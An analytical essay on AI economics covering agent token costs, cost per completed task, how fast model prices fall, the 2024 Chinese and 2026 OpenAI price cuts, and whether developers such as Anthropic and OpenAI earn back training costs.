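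Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how many tokens agents built on eight models from 2025 used when trying to fix 500 real software problems. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem with a single answer. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. Fixing a software problem is a much larger job than answering a question, so these ratios don't show how an agent's token use would compare on the same work.

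The cost of a task is hard to predict. When an agent tried the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Attempts of intermediate cost succeeded most often. In expensive attempts, agents often viewed or edited the same file repeatedly.

Using fewer tokens does not always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test that removed 38.4% of the tokens agents received from their tools. The bill rose by 6.8%, because the agents took extra steps to find the missing information.

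Wider use of agents can raise total spending even while token prices fall quickly. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. The paper attributes the growth to agents, but some of it may have come from new customers.

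### Cost per completed task

Agents often fail, so the cost of an attempt understates the cost of getting a task done. The usual formula, which *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies to each problem separately, is

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / probability of success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, success takes 1/p attempts on average. An agent that costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time therefore costs $0.80 per completed task. This assumes that a failure does not change the odds of the next attempt succeeding, and that someone can tell whether each attempt succeeded.

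Cheap models can look very good when measured by cost per completed task. Rolfes compares two models at July 2026 list prices, for a task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. Each attempt costs $0.60 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and about $0.13 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, a completed task costs $0.67 with Opus and $0.17 with Muse Spark.

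But a failed attempt may also waste a person's time. If each failure costs f dollars and an attempt costs a dollars, the cost per completed task becomes

(a + (1 − p)f)/p

Rolfes sets the cost of a failure, f, at $17, for about ten minutes of an employee's time. Opus then costs $2.56 per completed task and Muse Spark $5.83. Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $2.24. Rolfes assumed the success rates instead of measuring them, so the example shows only how failure costs can change which model is cheaper. Where an automatic test catches failures at almost no cost, Muse Spark would still be cheaper.

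The independence assumption often fails when people apply the formula to an average success rate across many tasks. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half a 10% chance. From the 50% average, the formula predicts two attempts per completed task. But most of the tasks that fail the first time are hard ones. If an agent makes up to two attempts at each task, it averages 1.5 attempts per task and completes 59% of them, which works out to 2.5 attempts per completed task. If it keeps trying until every task is done, it averages 5.6 attempts per task.

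Huang found the same pattern in records of a coding agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 tasks. The agent completed 59.7% of them on the first attempt, at $0.70 per completed task. Allowing up to four attempts raised this to 70%, at $1.32 per completed task. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, four attempts would have completed 97%, still at $0.70 each. Each additional completion actually cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth, so a fourth attempt was worth allowing only if a completed task was worth more than about $10.

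## How fast AI prices are falling and who keeps the savings

The coding agent in that test ran on a model from 2025, and the same work would probably cost less today. How much less depends on which of three prices you track. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen extremely fast, while the price of the best model on sale has gone both up and down. The price of a finished task matters most to a business but is the hardest to measure.

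### A fixed level of ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter on average. The estimate uses five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For different dates over the past three years, Epoch worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score, counting the full cost of answering a question and not just the price of a token. The cost fell faster on math (16- to 19-fold a year) than on game puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

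Their best-known example shows a much faster fall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

Much of the difference comes from timing. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of achieving that score is falling about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling only 4.7-fold a year. If the decline slows steadily in between, the cost drops about 140-fold in the first 18 months. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the early drop may come from shrinking profit margins.

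A single price cut may explain the rest. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026, according to a table in VeitB's *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. At the old price of $6 per million output tokens, four hundredths of a cent bought at most 67 tokens, which is very few for a hard science question. So the example probably uses the new price. At the old price, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

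Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall also varied with the score chosen. Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that they fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

### The models on sale

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked list prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models became about 7% cheaper per year, but the average price of the models on sale rose about 7% per year because the mix of models changed.

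To adjust for ability, Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into one ability score per model, and then fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × ability + month effect

The month effects show how the price of a given ability changes over time. In logarithms, the average price rose by 0.07 a year, while the improvement in the models was worth 0.58, so the price adjusted for ability fell by 0.51, or about 40% a year. Customers received the savings as better models at similar prices.

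The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Test questions can leak into training data, which makes newer models look better than they are. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the ability scale showed signs of this. Without them, the estimated fall is 29% a year, and the data are consistent with no fall at all. All of the decline came in 2025, half of it in two months when important new models arrived.

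Zhu's result is far below 13-fold partly because it gives every listed model equal weight, including expensive ones with few customers, while Epoch tracks only the lowest price for reaching each score. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year, or 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to heavily used models. Customers willing to switch models have therefore saved much more than the average fall in list prices would suggest.

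Customers who always want the best model have saved much less. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $15 for o1 in late 2024 and $75 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can serve, usually keep their launch price. Their successors tend to start at about the same price. The average price OpenRouter customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, although the models they used became more capable.

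### A finished task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the price falls by 40% but the task takes 67% more tokens, the customer saves nothing. Epoch's estimate accounts for changes in token use on benchmark questions, which are short and have answers that are easy to check. It may not apply to a long job in which an agent has to find files, recover from mistakes and get a person's approval for the result.

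Zhu tried to measure the price of a finished task, adjusted for ability, and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence that the price stayed the same. Zhu's token counts all come from July or August 2026, so they cannot show whether models had started using more or fewer tokens.

| Price | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | −92% (13-fold) |
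| A token, adjusted for ability | Zhu | −40% |
| A token from the same model | Zhu | −7% |
| A token from the average model on sale | Zhu | +7% |
| A finished task, adjusted for ability | Zhu | Unclear |

Developers also publish some task costs themselves. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Luna matched the larger GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Luna's tokens were about 40 times cheaper than Sol's at the time, so Luna apparently also used fewer of them. Sellers choose which of their test results to announce, so such comparisons are likely to show their products at their best.

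### Du's explanation for falling prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study by Mingdeng Du, tries to explain why token prices fell. Du collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on one day in March 2026, and Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models. The headline figure is a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. This compares the leading model of 2020 with a budget model of 2025. But the budget model was much better than GPT-3, so the price of GPT-3's level of ability fell even further.

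The study then divides models into tiers by price. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models under $0.50 and every 1.55 years among those between $0.50 and $5, with almost no trend among those above $5. Sorting models by price distorts these trends, because a type of model moves to a lower tier once it becomes cheap enough. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, since the main example of progress in the middle tier begins with GPT-4 at $30, above that tier's $5 limit.

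Du's central claim is that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The evidence is a Chow test, which checks whether a trend differs before and after a given date. Du tried many dates and picked the one with the highest test statistic, 5.74. The reported p-value of 0.005 would be correct only if Du had chosen the date in advance. In standard tables that account for such a search, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 5.9, so the result narrowly misses it. Only 16 of the prices in the test come from before the break.

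Even a clear break in the price trend would not be enough to identify its cause. Within about three months, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14, and OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at $0.15. Either better technology or fiercer competition could explain these prices.

The split between hardware and software has a similar problem. Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in costs to better software and model design and −0.9% to hardware, which would mean hardware slightly raised costs. The paper does not show the calculation. The 103.7% is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain, so it may include thinner profit margins. Another of Du's measures suggests that the best available technology improved about fourfold during 2024. But that measure uses each model's price as a stand-in for the resources needed to run it, so a price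 war would look the same as better technology.

*The Price of Progress* separates these causes more carefully. It limits the effect of margins by looking at open-weight models, which many firms can serve, and then removes the fall in hardware prices. It attributes the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year out of a total of 5- to 10-fold, to better algorithms. This suggests that algorithms are a major cause, but not the only one.

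Du also estimates that market concentration, measured by the HHI, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du had no sales data and used proxies for market share, so the direction is more believable than the exact numbers. More than half of the fall in the HHI had happened by early 2024, before the supposed start of the price war. Demirer and colleagues found no clear trend in concentration on OpenRouter during 2025. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" today, but the 2023 US merger guidelines count any market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

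### The Chinese price war of 2024

DeepSeek released V2 in early May 2024. On May 15, ByteDance began selling its main Doubao model to businesses for 0.8 yuan (about 11 cents) per million input tokens. On May 21, Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan (about $2.80) to 0.5 yuan (about 7 cents). Baidu made two of its smaller models free the same day.

V2's design helped DeepSeek charge a low price. The model used only 21 billion of its 236 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek reported that its key-value cache was 93% smaller than its previous large model's. A smaller cache lets a chip serve more users at once, as the earlier cost examples showed.

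Alibaba's price cut is much harder to explain by lower costs. Qwen-Long was already on sale, and its costs would have had to fall 40-fold for Alibaba to keep the same gross margin. Either the old price was far above cost or the new one was below it, and either way most of the cut came out of Alibaba's margin. Baidu lost money on every request to its free models, unless they brought in customers for its other services, as Encarta did for Microsoft.

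### OpenAI's price cuts in 2026

OpenAI cut prices three times in less than two months in 2026. The table shows prices per million tokens. The last two rows compare GPT-6 models with the GPT-5.6 models they replaced in September.

| Date | Model | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 to $0.20 | $6.00 to $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 to $2.00 | $15.00 to $12.00 |
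| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 to $4.00 | $30.00 to $20.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $4.00 to $2.00 | $20.00 to $10.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 to $0.10 | $1.20 to $0.50 |

OpenAI attributed the September prices to improvements in inference and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). This is plausible, particularly because the GPT-6 models were new and may have needed less computing power per token. OpenAI also mentioned improving efficiency in August, but promised the lower price for only three months. Efficiency gains do not normally expire, so the August cut looks more like a promotion.

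Competition probably also affected the timing of OpenAI's price cuts. OpenAI released the GPT-6 models 90 minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lowered the price of Astra, its most capable model, on November 17.

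OpenAI made the largest cut, 80%, to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna within weeks of the model's release. Suppose Luna originally cost OpenAI 20 cents to serve for every dollar of revenue, a gross margin of 80%. After the cut, the same tokens would bring in 20 cents, leaving no gross profit unless costs had also fallen. If costs had halved, OpenAI would keep 10 cents where it used to keep 80, a gross margin of 50%, and would have to sell eight times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. OpenAI does not publish its costs by model, so it is unknown how much of the price cut came from lower costs and how much from thinner margins.

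### How much more customers buy

A price cut can still raise revenue if customers buy enough extra tokens. The elasticity of demand, e, measures this response. When e is 1.2, a 1% price cut increases the quantity sold by about 1.2%. If e is constant, a price cut multiplies revenue by

(new price/old price)^(1 − e)

The table shows the effect of a tenfold price cut.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue |
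|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | 0.63 times as much |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 1.6 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Higher revenue doesn't guarantee higher profit, because the extra tokens cost money to serve. Suppose a seller facing a demand elasticity of 1.2 cuts its price from $1 to $0.10 per million tokens, which originally cost $0.40 to serve. If the cost also falls tenfold, to $0.04, gross profit and revenue both grow to about 1.6 times their original levels. If the cost falls only fivefold, to $0.08, gross profit drops by almost half.

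Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing firms that served the same open-weight model through OpenRouter. They used 32,539 daily observations and allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes in each model's popularity. When a firm's price was 1% lower, it served about 1.11% more tokens. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.5%, so the data do not show whether a price cut raises or lowers a firm's revenue.

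An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for firms that offer the same model, since under Bertrand competition nearly all customers would buy from the cheapest firm. At that elasticity, a firm maximizes its profit when its margin over marginal cost is 1/1.11, or about 90%, of its price. Few firms that serve open-weight models are likely to earn that much after paying for their chips. The estimate probably misses customers who take weeks or months to switch. The firms also differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses between them for many customers, so the estimate partly reflects how that software works.

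Demand in the whole market must be less elastic than demand for one firm's product, because a firm that cuts its price also takes customers from its rivals. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though people found many new uses for some very cheap models. Its evidence is weaker because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better.

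Over a longer period, OpenRouter's growth has been enormous. Its customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). The average price paid was roughly flat in 2025, so cheaper tokens cannot explain most of that year's growth. Better models, the spread of agents and OpenRouter's own popularity are more likely causes. If better models count as a lower price for the same ability, long-run demand could be quite elastic, but these figures don't show how much of the growth came from better models.

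### Who keeps a fall in costs

When the cost of serving a model falls, competition determines how much of the saving reaches customers. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a purchasing platform that illustrates this. Providers bid to answer a customer's query, and the platform picks the lowest bidder whose answers are good enough and pays it roughly the second-lowest bid. A provider's own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so it does best by bidding its true cost.

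At first, the platform does not know how good each provider's answers are, and the providers do not know exactly what each kind of task costs them. Both learn as queries come in. Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, nearly all queries eventually go to the cheapest qualified provider. That provider's average profit per query approaches the difference between its own cost and the second-lowest cost among qualified providers.

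In their example, two providers are equally good. The first has a cost of 1 cent per token and charges a fixed price of 6 cents, while the second has a cost of 4 cents and charges 7. A customer choosing between these fixed prices would pick the first provider and pay 6 cents. On the platform, the customer pays 4 cents and the first provider makes a profit of 3 cents. The table shows what happens on the platform if costs fall.

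| Change | Price | Profit of the cheapest provider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 cents | 3 cents |
| The cheapest provider's cost halves | 4 cents | 3.5 cents |
| The other provider's cost halves | 2 cents | 1 cent |
| Both costs halve | 2 cents | 1.5 cents |

If only the cheaper of two providers becomes more efficient, it keeps the whole saving. If both halve their costs, the price halves and so does the cheaper provider's profit. A new caching method that every provider can copy therefore mostly benefits customers, while a method that one provider keeps secret benefits that provider.

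The price also depends on the quality a customer needs. Suppose a third provider has a cost of 1.2 cents but makes more mistakes. For customers who can tolerate the mistakes, the price falls to 1.2 cents and the cheapest provider keeps only 0.2 cents. Customers who need better answers still pay 4 cents. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, Rontogiannis and colleagues found that the winner's margin varied widely with the task and the required quality, and that customers sometimes paid more than they would have at fixed prices.

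Most AI companies sell at list prices rather than through such auctions, which work best for repeated tasks with reliable checks, such as code with automatic tests. The result is still a useful guide to what happens when customers can easily compare providers. The example counts only serving costs, so the cheapest provider also has to pay for training its model out of the 3 cents it keeps.

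## Whether model developers earn back the cost of training

A model developer has to earn back the cost of training quickly, before a rival's model or its own next one takes over the sales. A model's profit therefore depends heavily on how many months it stays competitive.

### The lifetime profit of one model

Over its life, a model earns

Σ (pₜ − cₜ)qₜ − F

where pₜ is the price in period t, cₜ is the cost of serving one unit, qₜ is the number of units sold and F is the cost of training. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model and sells it for a year.

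| Quarter | Price per million tokens | Serving cost per million | Tokens sold | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $4 | 150 trillion | $900 million |
| 2 | $10 | $3 | 200 trillion | $1,400 million |
| 3 | $5 | $3 | 150 trillion | $300 million |
| 4 | $4 | $3 | 50 trillion | $50 million |

The model earns $2.65 billion in gross profit, $650 million more than its $2 billion training cost. Its price halves in the third quarter because a rival releases a better model. If the rival had been ready three months earlier, the developer would have missed the second quarter's sales and lost $750 million overall. The developer should still sell the model in the last quarter, when it keeps only $1 per million tokens, because the training cost is sunk.

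If a model's gross profit is G in its first month and falls by a fraction d every month, its gross profit eventually totals G/d. A model that starts at $500 million a month, with profit falling by 10% each month, earns $5 billion. If profit falls by 20% each month, the model earns $2.5 billion, so the developer can afford to spend only half as much on training.

### How profitable models can add up to a loss

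The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, argue that individual models earn back the cost of training them even when the company loses money. The company loses money because it is already paying for the next model, which costs much more.

Suppose a company trains one model a year and sells it the following year. Every model earns $1.50 of gross profit per dollar spent on training, and each costs four times as much to train as the one before. The table is in billions of dollars and ignores other costs.

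| Year | Gross profit from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | −10 |
| 4, if the cost of training stops rising | 24 | 16 | +8 |

The company loses $13.5 billion over the first three years, although every model earns 1.5 times its training cost. If a model earns m times its training cost and the next model costs g times as much to train, the company makes money only when m exceeds g. If the company could spread the cost of each model over the year in which it sold that model, as manufacturers do with machinery, it would report a profit of $2 billion in the third year instead of a loss of $10 billion.

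The company in the example can earn back its training costs, but this depends on its newest model, which is also its largest and has not earned anything yet. That model costs $16 billion, more than three times as much as the previous two combined. If it earned only half the expected $24 billion, the company would lose $4 billion on it, more than the $2.5 billion it made on the first two.

### Epoch AI's test on OpenAI

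In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. The three, who work with Epoch AI, had no figures for individual models, so they estimated OpenAI's total revenue and running costs over those four months, including older models and free use of ChatGPT.

| GPT-5's four months | Estimate |
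|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Compute for serving | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

Gross profit was about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%, but the other running costs used up nearly all of it. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, or $1.2 billion, which the table leaves out.

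OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5. At a gross profit of $500 million a month, GPT-5 earned back $2 billion over its four-month run, or 40 cents per dollar of research spending. It would have needed ten months to cover the full cost, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months of its release.

The uncertainty about gross margin does not change this result. Sevilla and colleagues give a 90% interval of 25% to 45%, and even at 45% the gross profit would be only $2.7 billion.

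It is much less clear how much of the $5 billion should count as GPT-5's cost. Some of it paid for failed experiments and for research that will help later models. But GPT-5 also drew on OpenAI's work for earlier models such as o1 and o3. Not counting the cost of that earlier work, GPT-5 paid for itself if its share of the $5 billion was less than 40%. Shares above and below 40% are both defensible, so the test does not settle whether GPT-5 was profitable on its own. It is stronger evidence about the company, whose gross profit fell far short of its research spending.

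Free users explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on serving paying customers and around $4 billion on serving free users. On revenue of $13.1 billion, serving only paying customers would have given it a gross margin of about 66%, rather than the reported 33%. Cutting off free users would not have kept the margin that high for long, because many paying customers start on the free version. But OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users.

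### The objection that research never stops

Amodei treats the next model as an optional investment. In the example above, a company that trained nothing in the fourth year would collect $24 billion and finish with a total profit of $10.5 billion. But in the fifth year it would have only an outdated model to sell. If customers leave as soon as a developer falls behind, research is a cost of keeping them, much like Atlassian's spending on rewriting its programs.

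Whether a model developer earns back the cost of training depends on how much it must spend on research to keep its existing customers. Suppose a developer makes a gross profit of $24 billion a year. If it could keep its customers by spending $10 billion a year on research, any research spending beyond that would be an optional bet on growth. If keeping them took the whole $24 billion, the business would earn nothing, however profitable each model looked by itself. Company accounts do not separate the two kinds of spending.

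Competition probably raises the amount developers need to spend on research. In Sutton's theory, a larger market leads firms to spend more on quality, and in the simple version they spend their entire gross profit on it. Research costs may therefore grow as fast as revenue even after the market matures.

Sevilla and colleagues are more optimistic and point to Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a developer that stops research soon has a worse model than its rivals, while a taxi app that stops subsidizing rides still offers much the same service.

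Anthropic does not seem to think it can stop training new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. Companies tend to describe risks in strong terms in a prospectus, but Anthropic's spending is consistent with this one.

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), published in the newsletter Exponential View, reports that models at most six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could reach 80% even if no customer gave up an old model, so the figure does not show that a model is nearly worthless after six months.

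Anthropic's revenue was about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, based on growth rates in *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026). If older models had kept all their sales and newer ones had taken only the growth, newer models would have made up 82% of second-quarter revenue. The same calculation gives 72% for the third quarter, so if Azhar's figure applies to that quarter, some customers must have switched to newer models.

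The 80% figure is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence of how fast an old model loses customers. It also doesn't distinguish between customers who leave for a rival and those who move to Anthropic's next model. Both shorten the old model's life, but only customers who leave for a rival reduce the company's revenue.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results on November 2. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

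The table combines the quarterly revenue and operating results from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) with the compute ratios given earlier. The first-quarter compute figure is the half-year total of $8.945 billion from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), minus the second-quarter figure.

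| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1,667 million | $974 million | −$567 million |

Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute by $2.2 billion. The incremental margin after all compute was therefore

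(6.8 − 2.2)/6.8 = 68%

Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute by $4.3 billion:

(5.4 − 4.3)/5.4 = 20%

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about 0.7 times its compute spending, according to Tully. That implies an incremental margin of roughly 85% going into 2026, so the figure has fallen twice in a row.

Lower prices explain a small part of the latest fall in incremental margin. Anthropic estimates that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If it had earned that revenue with the same usage and costs, the incremental margin would have been 28%. Lower prices therefore account for about 8 points of the 48-percentage-point fall. They may account for less, because some customers would have used Claude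 less at the higher prices.

The cost of short-term compute probably mattered more. A developer normally reserves most of its capacity years in advance, and few companies would have planned for revenue to grow 144% in one quarter, as Anthropic's did in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. The next table shows what the third quarter would have looked like at multi-year prices, depending on how much extra the short-term compute cost. It assumes that Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter.

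| Extra cost of short-term compute | Third-quarter compute at multi-year prices | Revenue per dollar of compute | Incremental margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | 20% |
| 25% | $8.9 billion | 1.91 | 39% |
| 50% | $8.2 billion | 2.07 | 51% |
| 100% | $7.4 billion | 2.30 | 67% |

Short-term compute would explain almost all of the fall in the incremental margin if it cost twice as much, but less than half if it cost 25% more. Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so some of the fall could be temporary.

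On this reading, the second quarter looked unusually good because demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and the third quarter includes the cost of catching up. Hobart jokes that Anthropic made the second-quarter profit by mistake, because it had meant to grow faster. The average of the two quarters is probably a better guide than either one. From the first quarter to the third, the incremental margin after all compute costs was 47%.

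The operating loss also includes $2.0 billion of noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. Adjusted profit still rose slightly, by about 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

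In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion, so whether the forecast was right depends on which measure of profit it used.

### Why the compute ratio is not a gross margin

Two developers with the same revenue per dollar of compute can earn different profits on additional sales. Suppose each has revenue of $100 million and spends $50 million on compute. The first spends $20 million on serving and $30 million on training, while the second spends the whole $50 million on serving. If sales double at the same prices and spending on training stays the same, the first developer's compute bill rises to $70 million and the second's to $100 million. After compute costs, the first keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue and the second keeps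 50 cents.

Anthropic is much closer to the first case. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of revenue for the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, so its gross margin was 85%, the same as DeepSeek's theoretical margin. Subtracting all compute costs instead of the cost of revenue would leave a margin of 45%.

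The 85% figure is uncertain. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, which can't be right if Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the entire research budget, including salaries. Gross margin also depends on how a company records the cost of serving free users. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counted it as marketing in the first half of 2025. If Anthropic did the same, its gross margin would exclude that cost too.

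If the $2.4 billion is right, Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion on compute for training, research and other purposes in six months. The drop in the incremental margin from 68% to 20% could then come from extra training rather than a higher cost of producing answers. Neither percentage measures what Anthropic earns by selling one more answer.

The figures allow a rough version of the GPT-5 test for Anthropic. Its gross profit (revenue less cost of revenue) was $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about twice what Epoch AI estimates the company spent in all of 2025 on research compute (about $4.1 billion) and on staff and other costs ($2.9 billion). OpenAI's gross profit, by contrast, covered 40% of four months of research costs.

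Anthropic's results for the half-year are the best evidence so far for Amodei's argument. Its gross profit was large compared with what it had spent on earlier models, and it made an operating loss of $693 million largely because it was spending so much more on research. But the comparison covers only one half-year of unusually fast growth, and it attributes all sales to new models, including sales to existing customers.

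One likely reason for the difference from OpenAI is the mix of customers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, so heavy users bring in more money as well as costing more to serve. OpenAI spent almost half of its serving budget on people who paid nothing.

### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026, so most of what is known about its finances comes from press reports. In 2025, it spent about $15 billion on research and development, which was more than its revenue, and its gross margin fell to 33%, from about 40% in 2024.

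Those figures are nearly a year old, and OpenAI has since released several new models and cut prices sharply, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2026 results. In 2025, Anthropic's gross margin was about 40%, only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI compared those accounts with estimates for Anthropic based on press reports. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

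| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for serving | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Compute for research | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Margin after compute for serving | 40% | 28% | 67% |
| Compute for research per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

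Z.ai kept the largest share of its revenue after paying to serve its models, but it was the furthest from covering its research. It had $18 million left after serving costs, while its research compute cost $183 million. At the same margins, Z.ai would have needed about ten times its revenue to cover its research compute, and MiniMax would have needed more than nine times its own revenue. These estimates exclude staff costs.

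Both companies spent far less on research than Anthropic, but they had even less revenue to spread it over. The term F/q in the formula for average cost represents this effect. A developer can reduce F by training cheaper models, but only if customers will still pay for them. The table does not rule out the two companies catching up, because it shows them when they were young, in 2025, a year when Anthropic was also losing money heavily. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

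### Fixed commitments and customers who can leave

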